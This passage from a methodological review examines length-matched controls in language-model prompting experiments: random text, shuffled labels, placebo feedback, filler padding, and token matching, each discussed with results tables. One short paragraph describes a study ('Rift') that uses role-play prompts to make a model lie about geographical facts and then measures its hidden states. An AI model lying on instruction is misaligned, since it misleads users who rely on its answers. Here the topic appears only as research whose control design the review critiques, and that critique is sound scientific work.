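| DeepSeek R1 14B | | | 0.295 | 0.179 | 0.116 | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9% | +2.5 | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 13% |
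| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.3% | −2.5 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | | | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 20% |

The abstract states that length accounts for 40–79% of the shift, but the range in the table is 11–79%, and only three models are above 40%. The text also gives Gemma's content share as 14%, but it works out to 88% from the figures in the table.

### Does content delta reverse the result?

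Ovcharov reports that content delta predicts how much a model gains from demonstrations (ρ = 0.65, p = 0.043, ten models), but the raw shift doesn't (r = 0.20). This suggests that models whose states respond more to the content of the demonstrations benefit more from them, which is the opposite of what the distortion hypothesis predicts.

These two figures come from different statistics. The first is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. Recalculating both from the table gives:

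| Predictor of the gain on news | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Raw shift | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Content delta | 0.42 | 0.65 |

All four are positive, so subtracting the random-text shift doesn't reverse anything. Even before the subtraction, the raw shift doesn't support the idea that bigger shifts do more harm.

The improvement in the Spearman correlation depends entirely on Llama. Raw shift and content delta rank the other nine models in the same order, so both have a correlation of about 0.52 with the gain, which isn't significant for nine models. Among these nine, the shift with random text correlates more strongly with the gain (0.78) than content delta does. Llama is also the only model that Ovcharov ran in a compressed 4-bit version, which might affect its hidden states.

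(The paper reports that leaving out Granite lowers the correlation for content delta from 0.65 to 0.50. According to the table, leaving out Granite raises it to 0.86, and leaving out Llama lowers it to 0.52.)

The model's accuracy without demonstrations is a simpler and stronger predictor of the gain than content delta, with a Spearman correlation of −0.72. Some of this correlation arises because the gain is measured from that starting score, but models that start low also have more room to improve. Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without demonstrations, about half of what guessing would give, so much of its 47.5-point gain may come from learning which labels to write. Content delta also tends to be higher in models that start low (a correlation of −0.83), so ten models are too few to show whether it helps predict the gain once starting accuracy is known.

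#### Why the two shifts can't simply be subtracted

Cosine distances don't add like lengths along a line. Suppose random text turns the hidden state 30° one way and demonstrations turn it 30° the other way. Both cosine distances are 0.13, so the content delta is zero, even though the two states are 60° apart.

Random text shifts Llama's state by an angle of about 42°, and demonstrations shift it by about 47°, so the angle between the two resulting states could be anything from about 5° to 89°. A small content delta could therefore mean that demonstrations have almost the same effect as random text or a completely different one. Comparing h_demo directly with h_rand would have distinguished these possibilities. Without that comparison, content delta can serve as an index, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

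Ovcharov used random text only to measure hidden states, so content delta also doesn't measure the effect of content on accuracy. We don't know how many questions the models would have answered correctly with random text.

#### Hiding the demonstrations from Llama

Ovcharov also blocked attention from the last token of Llama's prompt to the demonstrations. Accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% without demonstrations. He concludes that the content of the demonstrations lowers this model's accuracy, while their length raises it.

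Masking added only seven correct answers out of 204, and the masked prompt got only two more right than the bare prompt. By an exact McNemar's test, the difference of seven would be significant only if masking made at most one correct answer wrong, and the difference of two couldn't be significant. The masking was incomplete, because the news text could still attend to the demonstrations and pass information from them to the last token. Masked text is also a doubtful way to measure the effect of length, as Liu's results showed.

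#### What else random text changes

Ovcharov acknowledges that random text also differs from demonstrations in predictability and grammar. Llama's state moved 18 times as far as Gemma's in response to random text, but this may reflect how Llama handles gibberish rather than length. The control therefore doesn't justify calling that part of the shift a "length artifact".

A fluent control avoids this problem. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that aren't there. The control was a reminder of roughly equal length that, for most tasks, only asked the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice. The control changed the model's internal features less than the tested reminder did, or changed them inconsistently. Both texts were sensible instructions,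 so strangeness can't easily explain the difference.

### Keeping the demonstrations and changing their labels

Another approach is to keep the demonstrations but corrupt only one part of them. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, did this with six models, from GPT-2 Large to the original GPT-3. They scored each model in two ways. The direct method picks the label most probable after the text, and the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable. They tested on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations.

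Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and most of the benefit of demonstrations remained. Other changes lowered scores more. The examples in this table are invented.

| Demonstration | What it loses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The striker scored twice." Topic: health | The correct pairing | 0 to 5 points below correct labels |
| "Press the lid until it clicks." Topic: health | The pairing and the kind of text | Usually another 3 to 16 points lower |
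| "The striker scored twice." Topic: ladder | The pairing and the real labels | Another 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| "The striker scored twice." | The labels and the paired format | Close to no demonstrations, or worse |

Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. On this view, the model can already distinguish sports from health, and the demonstrations only need to indicate that this is the task.

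The small drop in performance from random labels is less surprising for tasks with two labels, because about half of the random labels are correct. Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations with only wrong labels. In three of four combinations of model and task type, these kept at least 92% of the improvement from demonstrations, but GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. Two of those three combinations used MetaICL, a model trained specifically to use demonstrations, which was especially insensitive to their labels.

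### Later tests of wrong labels

The first re-examination came within months. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objects that averages over datasets hide large effects. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by about 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.3 points for every percentage point of labels made wrong. The paper also proposes a measure of how much of the benefit depends on correct labels:

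label effect ratio = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score without demonstrations)

If a model scores 60% without demonstrations, 75% with randomly labeled demonstrations and 80% with correctly labeled ones, then 5 of the 20 points gained, or a quarter, depend on pairing inputs with their correct labels.

When one label is much more common than the other, as is typical of hate speech data, flipping every label makes the rare label the common one, and a model may copy the new proportions. But the changed proportions can't explain the whole effect of wrong labels. With balanced demonstrations on such datasets, the average drop from entirely correct to entirely wrong labels was still about 19 points for GPT-NeoX and 31 for GPT-J.

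In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the random-label test on LLaMA and Falcon models. When models did better than guessing with correctly labelled demonstrations, random labels almost always lowered the probability they assigned to the right answer, even where accuracy barely changed. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw little effect because their study measured only the chosen answers, stopped at 16 demonstrations, used just one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and included tasks on which the models were close to guessing.

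Kossen and colleagues also built a task from private messages between two of them, and asked models to identify who wrote each message. The models could not have seen these messages in training, yet demonstrations raised their accuracy well above guessing. So models can, to some extent, learn a new pairing of inputs and labels from a prompt.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested whether models learn the pairing of inputs with labels or only recognize a familiar task. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1. Each symbol always stood for the same class, but the prompt didn't explain which, so a model could learn this only from the demonstrations. Accuracy with symbols rose steeply with model size, while accuracy with real labels assigned at random hardly changed. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models were more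 accurate with symbols than with random labels.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tests models on demonstrations whose labels are all reversed. It scores their answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score 0%. GPT-3 models fell to the level of guessing but not clearly below it, and only larger models could follow the reversed labels.

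*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) followed the design of Min and colleagues with newer models of only about 1 billion parameters. On tasks that require understanding a passage, the models' accuracy varied considerably with the share of correct labels, so size isn't the whole explanation.

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations show how much the choice of control matters.

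| Task | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

On film reviews, correct demonstrations are worth 2 points compared with none and 45 compared with reversed ones. Nearly all of the larger figure is the harm done by misleading labels. On duplicate questions, most of the 38-point gain survives the reversal, so it must come from something other than the correct pairing. (The paper's headline result, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is true by definition. It counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.)

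### What each control isolates

Random text removes the labels, the format, the kind of text and the correct pairing all at once. If correct demonstrations beat random text, any of these could be the reason. Shuffled labels keep the first three and very nearly the same length, so the difference between correct and shuffled labels comes mainly from the pairing. But shuffled labels can't reveal a length effect, because both prompts are equally long. An experiment with four conditions would separate more of the causes:

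- random text − bare = length effect, for this particular filler
- shuffled labels − random text = effect of the format, the kind of text and the label words
- correct labels − shuffled labels = effect of the pairing

The last difference still includes any harm from wrong labels, so it can overstate what the correct pairing contributes.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent experiment, which used images. Models were asked to count the legs of animals, some with an unusual number, such as a three-legged peacock. Models often answer with the normal number instead of counting. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B with different sets of 16 demonstrations.

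| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
| Counting in pictures of flat shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming animals' colors | 34.6% |
| Counting animals' legs, with blank images | 28.4% |
| Naming the colors of flat shapes | 20.2% |

The content effect of the normal demonstrations is 11 points when measured against counting shapes, 26 against blank images and 34 against naming the colors of shapes. Added context alone clearly doesn't produce the gain. But blank images and color questions aren't neutral comparisons, because a demonstration that gives a number of legs for a blank image teaches the model to answer without using the image, and one that answers with a color demonstrates the wrong task.

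In another test, on simple images, the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell from 81.1% without demonstrations to 57.5% with 32 demonstrations whose labels were shuffled. The accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter version barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The same control can therefore have very different effects on models in the same family.

Shuffled demonstrations can also serve as a baseline for hidden states. Wang, Tse and Zhu ran models on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output from normal demonstrations, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. This shows how the internal change affects the right answer, which the angle between two states can't show. Ovcharov suggests shuffled and wrongly labelled demonstrations as finer controls. For Granite, they could show whether its unusually large shift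 comes from the pairing of texts and topics or from seeing a repeated layout with the same seven labels.

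## Irrelevant text in place of instructions, feedback and earlier turns

Besides demonstrations, people add instructions, vocabulary notes and reports of failed tests to a prompt in the hope of better answers, and in a conversation the prompt also includes the model's earlier replies. Researchers have replaced each of these with irrelevant text of about the same form or length. Content made a measurable difference for two of them, the tests that the model's program had failed and the model's earlier replies, both of which came from its own work on the problem. General text, such as a skill file for a whole type of work, did no better than its irrelevant substitute. A second study of test failures also found no content effect, but it was too small to be conclusive.

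### A skill file against a guide to office supplies

Huang's study of skill files controls token count most closely of these experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each of the four skills in a single session, and nobody edited them. Each skill contains a note on when to use it, a procedure, worked examples and reference notes. Putting the whole skill file before the task raised the average input from 287 tokens to 1,293.

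The 56 tasks divide evenly into cleaning data files, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing structured reports. A program checked every output. For a query task, it ran the model's query on a small database and compared the result with the expected one. Huang tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two of them were tested both with and without extended reasoning, making nine configurations. Each configuration attempted each task three times per condition and passed if at least two attempts succeeded. In the main experiment, all three attempts agreed in 93.4% of cases.

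The control, an office-supply guide, has its own steps, examples and notes. Huang chose coherent instructions because random strings could distract a model in a way that no real skill file would. Ovcharov's random text has this weakness. Huang doesn't treat the guide as harmless, because unrelated instructions can also change what a model does.

The token counts come from two OpenAI tokenizers. For data cleaning, the control was 0.55% shorter than the skill by one tokenizer's count and 0.84% longer by the other's. Six of the nine configurations use Google or Anthropic models, which have different tokenizers, so the lengths probably match closely there too, but this is unverified.

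The table gives the three effects on the pass rate with their intervals. The last column shows how many of the 504 outcomes (one for each task and configuration) changed from fail to pass and from pass to fail.

| Effect | Points | 95% interval | Gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.4 | −3.4 to +0.6 | 14 / 21 |
| Content | +0.6 | −2.2 to +3.4 | 26 / 23 |
| Total | −0.8 | −3.8 to +2.0 | 19 / 23 |

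The interval for the content effect includes a modest benefit, and Huang acknowledges that the study can't rule out effects of 1 to 3 points. An average benefit that small could reflect a larger gain on some tasks. With the bare prompt, 28 tasks had pass rates above 80% and 11 had pass rates below 30%, which leaves 17 of medium difficulty. If a skill helped only on those 17, a gain of 10 points there would raise the overall average by 3 points. There is no sign of such a gain, though, as the full skill scored 2.6 points below the bare prompt on those tasks, with an interval from −11.1 to +5.2.

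The skill's advice probably did affect some outcomes, but the gains and losses nearly canceled out, leaving a content effect near zero. Between the skill and the control, 49 of the 504 outcomes changed, which is more than we would expect by chance. The three attempts at each task disagreed in 6.6% of cases. Even if all of these came from tasks that a model passes half the time, rerunning the same prompts would change only about 22 of the 504 majority votes.

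One of Huang's examples shows how a skill can do harm. The task was to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The skill's reference notes had a general rule to fill gaps in number columns from neighboring values and gaps in text columns with "UNKNOWN". With these notes in the prompt, the output followed the general rule and failed the check. Huang suggests that conflicts like this explain why the skill did worst on data cleaning. The control makes it possible to check this explanation:

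| Type of work | Bare | Control | Skill | Length effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 88.9% | 89.7% | 91.3% | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Structured reports | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Data cleaning | 57.1% | 52.4% | 50.8% | −4.7 | −1.6 |
| Statistical tests | 29.4% | 27.8% | 28.6% | −1.6 | +0.8 |

The guide to office supplies has no rules about missing ages, yet it lowered the pass rate on data cleaning almost as much as the skill did. The net loss was eight of the 126 outcomes with the skill and six with the guide. Conflicting advice can therefore account for only a small part of the average loss, and with so few outcomes the whole loss might be chance. Huang also added a line to the prompt saying that the task's instructions override the skill's. This should have helped a good deal if conflicts were the main problem, but it gained just one outcome on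 data cleaning.

The experiment didn't test an expert-written skill, so its result is harder to interpret. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which Huang cites, human-written skills raised scores by 16.2 points, while generated ones gave no overall benefit. If an expert-written skill had also raised the pass rate on Huang's tasks, that would have shown that good advice can help on these tasks and that the generated advice was at fault. Without that comparison, the generated skills may have been poor, or the tasks may leave little for any skill to improve.

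### Vocabulary notes for a French model

A much smaller model gave a similar result. In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model on French alone for the BabyLM challenge, which limits training text to 100 million words. To help the model with English test questions, they put a list of French–English word pairs before each one. This seemed to raise scores by 5 to 9 points.

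But the prompts with the word list also used a French answer template, while those without it used an English one. Wasserman and Beauchemin then repeated the test with the French template in every prompt and added two controls, one with the same number of unrelated word pairs and one that paired each English word with itself.

| Benchmark | Bare | Relevant pairs | Unrelated pairs | Words paired with themselves |
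|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| RTE | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| MNLI | 32.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.0% |
| Average gain | | +2.33 | +2.60 | +1.60 |

With the template held constant, the relevant pairs raised the average by only 2.33 points, so more than half of the original gain probably came from the template. Unrelated pairs did slightly better, so the content effect was −0.27 points. Wasserman and Beauchemin conclude that the notes' content is irrelevant and that the remaining gain comes from the prompt's structure.

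Even that gain may not reflect better understanding, because all of these scores are close to guessing. Random guessing would score about 50% on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, and about 33% on MNLI, which has three possible answers. On RTE, which has two, the score was identical in all four conditions, as it would be if the model gave the same answer every time. The added text may have only changed which answer word the model tended to produce. A model this weak in English may also be unable to use a good vocabulary list, so the test is weak evidence about whether such lists help larger models.

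Wasserman and Beauchemin added these controls only after seeing the apparent gain. They also found that retraining the model on the same sentences in a different order changed a related score by 4.9 points. That doesn't affect the comparison between the word lists, which all used one trained model, but another model trained the same way might not show a 2-point gain.

### Test failures as feedback

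When a model's program fails its tests, a common remedy is to show the model the program and the failures and ask for a correction. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) aimed to separate the parts of this feedback. İşcan preregistered the study by recording the hypotheses and statistical tests before the main run, in the project's own version history and not in an outside registry.

İşcan tested three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on Python problems that they had failed in all eight earlier attempts, for a total of 290 model-problem pairs. In each condition, a model made four more attempts at each problem, and İşcan counted the problem as solved if at least one program passed both the public tests and tests that never appeared in any prompt.

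| Contents of the prompt | Average length in characters | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 406 | 26 |
| Problem and failed program | 1,290 | 8 |
| Problem and test failures | 655 | 15 |
| Problem, failed program and test failures | 1,483 | 26 |
| Problem, failed program and generic bullets | 1,476 | 11 |

The generic bullets are the placebo. Where the real feedback has a line such as "sort_list([3, 1]) should return [1, 3]", the placebo has one such as "The function should handle all valid inputs" (both examples are invented). The two versions have the same failed program, correction request, template and number of bullets, and their average lengths differ by only seven characters. İşcan didn't match the exact number of tokens, the vocabulary, how many numbers appear or the input–output notation, so the real feedback could have helped partly because it looks like test cases.

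With the real failures, the models solved 22 problems that they didn't solve with the placebo, and the reverse happened 7 times. The content effect is therefore 15 problems out of 290, or 5.2 percentage points, with an interval from 1.7 to 8.8. Unlike the advice in the skill files, the content of this feedback helped more than its placebo did.

Even so, the feedback was of no practical use, because the models did just as well when they started again from the problem alone. Compared with that bare condition, they solved 15 fewer problems with the placebo version, and replacing the placebo with the real failures raised the count by 15, for a total effect of zero. Starting again and using the real feedback each solved 20 problems that the other missed.

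Most of the harm appears when the failed program is added to the prompt. When İşcan added only the request for a correction to the bare problem, the models still solved 23, so the request alone does not explain the harm. That leaves the program's content or the roughly 800 characters it adds. İşcan suspects that a wrong program draws the model back toward the same mistake, but acknowledges that separating this effect from length would require a test with meaningless code of equal length.

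The evidence for the content effect was also weaker in other samples. On 60 further combinations of model and problem, three were solved only with the placebo and one only with the real failures. These four differences are too few to refute the main result. A later test, which was not preregistered, used 69 combinations where an earlier program had passed at least a third of the public tests, and only one more was solved with the real failures than with the placebo. So far there is no good evidence that the main result extends beyond the original 290.

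#### Errors learned from earlier failures

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), a second preregistered study, used a more elaborate kind of feedback. A controller program learned from past errors and used them to write repair prompts for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model had four attempts at each of 40 difficult problems, and only the public tests counted towards solving them. It solved 10 problems with the live controller, 12 with a placebo that kept the problem and the layout but removed the error content, 8 when the prompt described errors from a different problem, and 7 when the controller stopped learning during the run.

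İşcan then trained the model on the errors instead of putting them in the prompt. Each of the 1,964 training examples paired a problem with a failed program and a description of its errors. The control shuffled the descriptions so that they were attached to the wrong problems, which kept the amount and form of the training text the same. The model solved 8 problems without any training, 8 after training on the correctly matched descriptions and 10 after training on the shuffled ones.

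Neither test established an effect of content, but the study could hardly have detected an effect the size of the first one, a lead of 15 problems in 290. That corresponds to about 2 in 40, and İşcan had required a lead of 5 over the placebo before crediting the content of the prompts. Only four outcomes differed between training on real pairs and training on shuffled ones. Even if all four had favored the real pairs, a one-sided exact test would have given a p-value of 0.06. İşcan rightly doesn't claim that the conditions are equivalent.

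In the pilot for this study, the first version of the placebo mistakenly removed the problem along with the error content, and replaced it with a generic prompt and a made-up function name. Almost any real feedback would have outperformed that placebo. İşcan noticed the mistake and restored the problem before the main run.

### The model's own earlier replies

In a long conversation, much of the prompt is text the model wrote itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether these earlier replies affect the final answer. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on 627 instructions from six kinds of task. When a simulated user revealed an instruction piece by piece over several turns, scores were 14 to 22 points lower than when the model received it all at once.

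To find out how much of this loss came from the model's own replies, they replaced every reply except the last in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages the same and had the model write a new final answer. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points (interval 1.3 to 4.1), about a seventh of the loss.

This edit removes the replies' content and also makes the conversation much shorter. So for a smaller set of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply.

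| Replacement for the earlier replies | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Acknowledged" once | +6.9 | +2.4 to +11.5 |
| "Acknowledged" repeated to the original length | +6.8 | +2.7 to +11.0 |

The two versions differ by only 0.1 points, so shortening the conversation doesn't explain the improvement. The original replies have a content effect of −6.8 points and a length effect of −0.1. But the interval for the difference runs from −3.9 to +3.5, so a length effect of a few points remains possible.

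Li and colleagues also matched the filler to the original replies by word count, not token count. They counted every stretch of text between spaces as one word, even "sorted(set(names))", so the filler that replaced replies full of code could easily have had fewer tokens than those replies. A long run of one word is itself strange text, like the whitespace in Liu's experiment, but it did no visible harm here.

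The average combines large gains and large losses. Across all 2,973 conversations, removing the earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that call for a correct software command and lowered them by 13.3 points on programming. A plausible reason is that early replies often contain guesses made before the user has given all the details. Those guesses would mislead a model writing a command, while an unfinished program would give it something to build on. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points on average, while the other four models gained. On tasks scored as right or wrong, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

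Li and colleagues next took 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the complete instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. Replacing a reply raised the score by an average of 14.8 points, and at least one replacement helped in 63.7% of the conversations. Among the 157 conversations with right-or-wrong answers, at least one replacement turned the failure into a success in 48.4%.

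These last figures probably overstate the influence of single replies. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, and where the original answer was wrong, a new attempt could only match or improve on it. They also made about six attempts per conversation. If rerunning an unchanged conversation corrected the answer 10% of the time, six independent reruns would correct it at least once in 47% of conversations, close to the reported 48.4%. The 10% is only an assumption, but the answers did vary between runs at temperature 0. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the most influential replacements twice more, 17 didn't have the same kind of effect every time. Replaying the unchanged conversations equally often would show how much of the improvement comes from removing a reply and how much from trying again.

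## How to build and read a length-matched control

Researchers have used spaces, dots, random words, essays and a guide to office supplies as length controls. Each can match a text's token count but differs from the text in other ways, so each supports a different claim. In the table, "the text" means the text whose effect the researcher wants to measure.

| Control | What it holds equal | What it leaves different | Claim it can support |
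|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Token count, position of the question | Everything else, and long runs of spaces are strange in themselves | The text does better than blank space |
| Repeated periods | The same, if the tokenizer doesn't merge them | Everything else, and some models compute over periods placed after the question | The text does better than dots in the same place |
| Random tokens | Token count, position, some variety of tokens | Grammar, predictability, form, subject | The text does better than gibberish |
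| Neutral prose | Token count, position, fluency | Subject, form, whether it gives instructions | The text does better than ordinary prose |
| Irrelevant text of the same form | Token count, position, layout, style | Subject, and perhaps instructions that conflict with the task | The subject of the text matters |
| Shuffled or mismatched content | Nearly everything, including the kind of text | Whether the content fits the question | The right match helps, or a wrong one harms |
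| Masked filler | Visible tokens as in the bare prompt, position numbers as in the long one | Empty gaps between positions, which are rare in training | The model is sensitive to such gaps |

A control that resembles the text more closely supports a narrower claim. It can also mislead the model, because its content almost fits. Meng and Chen (2026) found this problem in *PsyAgent*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B a description of an invented person and had it fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The score is 100 minus the average error over five traits, in percentile points. They then removed the person's background profile or replaced it with that of somebody with a different personality.

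| Background profile | Average prompt length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 514.3 tokens | 72.2 |
| None | 285.6 tokens | 55.2 |
| Another person's | 513.9 tokens | 55.7 |

The mismatched prompts differed from the originals by an average of 2.7 tokens. The length effect is +0.5 points and the content effect is +16.5, so the shorter prompt can't explain the loss. Meng and Chen acknowledge that another person's profile may contradict the rest of the prompt, in which case some of the 16.5 points would be harm from the wrong profile. The score was about the same with no profile, so either the contradictions did little harm or some benefit of the longer prompt offset it. Testing a profile of equal length that gives no clue to personality would help distinguish these two possibilities.

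A model that answered 50 for every trait would score 70, because the target traits were spread evenly over six values from 0 to 100. The tested model barely beat this baseline with the right profile and did much worse without it. Much of the content effect may therefore come from the profile preventing extreme wrong answers.

### Fix the claim first

The hint for Ana's library-book question ends with the reminder that March has 31 days. To test whether that fact helps, a researcher could change it to "April has 30 days", which is true but doesn't help with a loan that ends on 10 April. This control keeps the advice to count forward, so it can't show whether the hint as a whole is useful. To test that, the researcher could replace the whole hint with an equally long instruction about sharpening pencils. The sentence about green cushions isn't an instruction, so a comparison with it would mix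 the benefit of the hint's content with any benefit of being told to do something.

*Rift* (2026) claims more than its control allows. It reports a measure of a model's hidden states for 20 geographical facts, once with honest prompts and once with role-play instructions that make the model lie. Because the lying prompts are longer, the paper also tests the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens added to the front. The measure was 0.160 for the honest prompts, 0.179 with padding and 0.238 for the lying prompts. The paper concludes that the gap is due to deception and not length. The control shows that this padding closes only about a quarter of the gap. But the lying prompts also differ in their role-play instructions, so attributing the gap to deception would require testing a role-play prompt of equal length that calls for honest answers.

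### Match tokens with the tested model's own tokenizer

Word counts are a poor guide to token counts. The word "pause" may be one token, while a large number takes several. The mismatch is worse across languages. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) gives the example of "informasjonstetthet", a single Norwegian word for "information density". Tokenizers designed mainly for English split Norwegian into more pieces, so the same content can have fewer words but more tokens in Norwegian than in English.

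*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a procedure for reaching a target length. For each model and type of filler, a program guesses a number of words, counts the resulting tokens, and keeps halving the range of possible word counts until the token count is close enough to the target. It counts tokens with the model's own tokenizer for open models and with Anthropic's token-counting service for Claude. It's best to count the tokens in the finished prompt, because a tokenizer may merge characters where the filler meets the question.

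Some researchers make the control longer than the tested text. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) compares prompts that name persuasion strategies with six wordings of a generic prompt, all longer than the average strategy prompt. A win for the strategies is more convincing if extra length helps the control, but extra length could also hurt it and make the comparison unfair. Equal lengths are safer because nobody knows in advance which effect length will have.

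#### Matching by selection

When the two conditions use different questions, researchers often pair questions of similar length instead of adding filler. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether the hidden states of a small Qwen model distinguish reasoning problems from factual questions. The first comparison used competition mathematics and short trivia, and a classifier given only the token count could separate them with about 96.5% accuracy. Strict pairing by length removed the length difference but left only 20 usable examples.

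Nabi then pooled four datasets with 97,477 distinct examples, sorted them into bins 10 tokens wide, and drew a balanced set of 400. Length alone still identified the group 65% of the time, against 50% by chance, perhaps because the reasoning problems tended to be longer within each bin. Vocabulary alone identified it 96% of the time. The hidden states reached 99.75%, but given these checks, that result is little evidence about reasoning itself, and Nabi doesn't claim otherwise. Selecting by length also changes what the sample represents, since math problems that match trivia questions in length are likely to be unusually short.

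### Keep the evidence and the question in place

Replacing the hint with filler of equal length keeps Ana's question in the same position. But in a prompt made of several documents, replacing one can shift all the others. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *RoutePrism*, a study of assistants that can keep only some of a user's past conversations. In their running example, the assistant's memory drops a record about the joy of creating a budget with friends, and a later question is about that experience.

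They first equalized the total token count of the prompts they compared. For a memory that keeps the three most recent records, they also added padding so that the evidence and the question started at the same positions. They then tested GPT-5.6 Luna with four versions of the prompt on 36 four-option questions.

| Records in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As stored, with the needed record | 94.0% |
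| As stored, without it | 26.9% |
| Needed record put back | 91.7% |
| Another record put in the same place | 16.7% |

The last two versions match in length, number of records and record positions, but their scores differ by 75 points. Without the needed record, the model did about as well as guessing. This is expected, because the researchers chose questions for which only one version of the memory contained a record that directly supported the answer. The control still rules out the restored record's length and its place in the prompt as explanations for the difference.

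The length match may be less exact for Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, because the researchers counted tokens with an OpenAI tokenizer and Qwen has its own. Restoring the record helped Qwen much less, but there's no sign that a small mismatch in length caused this.

### Use two fillers and keep the bare prompt

Xu and colleagues padded their prompts by repeating either "one" or "x". In one test, a memory processed the same records in their original order and in reverse, which changed the records it kept. Reversing the order raised accuracy by 44 points with the "one" padding and 35 with the "x" padding. For the memory that keeps the three most recent records, the changes were +2.8 and −0.2 points. The large gain clearly doesn't depend on which padding was used, although its exact size might. If they had used only the "one" padding, the 2.8-point change could have been mistaken for a slight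 improvement.

Repeated "one" and repeated "x" are very similar, so a better pair would be two fillers with different weaknesses, such as neutral prose and a repeated token. In *Score × Decoder* (2026), a countdown improved how well a base model's scores ranked its answers, but dots had no measurable effect. A researcher who used only the countdown might have attributed the improvement to length. Neither filler helped in a chat model.

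The two fillers should go in the same place as the text. Brauer and colleagues found that dots can raise accuracy when they come after the question but not before it.

The experiment should include the bare prompt even when the claim is only about content. If the prompt with the text scores 5 points higher than the prompt with filler, the text may have raised the score or the filler may have lowered it, and only the bare prompt's score can help distinguish these. All four of Xu and colleagues' prompts contain several records and are the same length, so comparing them shows how much the right record helps, but not how much a longer prompt lowers the score.

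### Vary the format separately

Changing a prompt's text often changes its format too, as when Wasserman and Beauchemin's word lists came with a French answer template. Testing each text in each format separates the two effects. Xu and colleagues did this with a memory that stores summaries, crossing two versions of its contents with two arrangements of its blocks. All four prompts for a question had the same token count. Averaged over the arrangements, changing the contents changed accuracy by 7.1 points (interval −0.2 to 15.7). Averaged over the contents, rearranging the blocks changed it by 4.2 points (interval 0.4 to 8.0).

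If they had changed the contents and the arrangement together, they would have attributed to the contents an effect that came partly from the arrangement. The contents influenced the answers about three times as much in one arrangement as in the other, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Repeat the runs and pair the questions

Each condition needs several runs because some answers change even when the prompt doesn't. In the test with reversed records and "one" as padding, two answers to the same prompt disagreed 10% of the time, while answers to the two different prompts disagreed 63% of the time. Xu and colleagues subtract the first figure from the second, which leaves 53 percentage points of disagreement that rerunning can't explain.

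Another set of prompts also served as a check on chance variation. Putting the missing record back recreated the original prompt word for word in 62 of 66 cases. The original prompts scored 87.5% and the restored versions 88.1%, so chance changed the average very little.

The analysis should then compare the conditions question by question and keep every question, because dropping unusable answers can bias the result. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 wrote out their reasoning in about 60% and 90% of outputs when asked to generate counting filler. Models reason in writing more often on hard problems, so discarding those answers leaves an easier set of problems and makes accuracy with filler look better than it is.

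### How many questions the experiment needs

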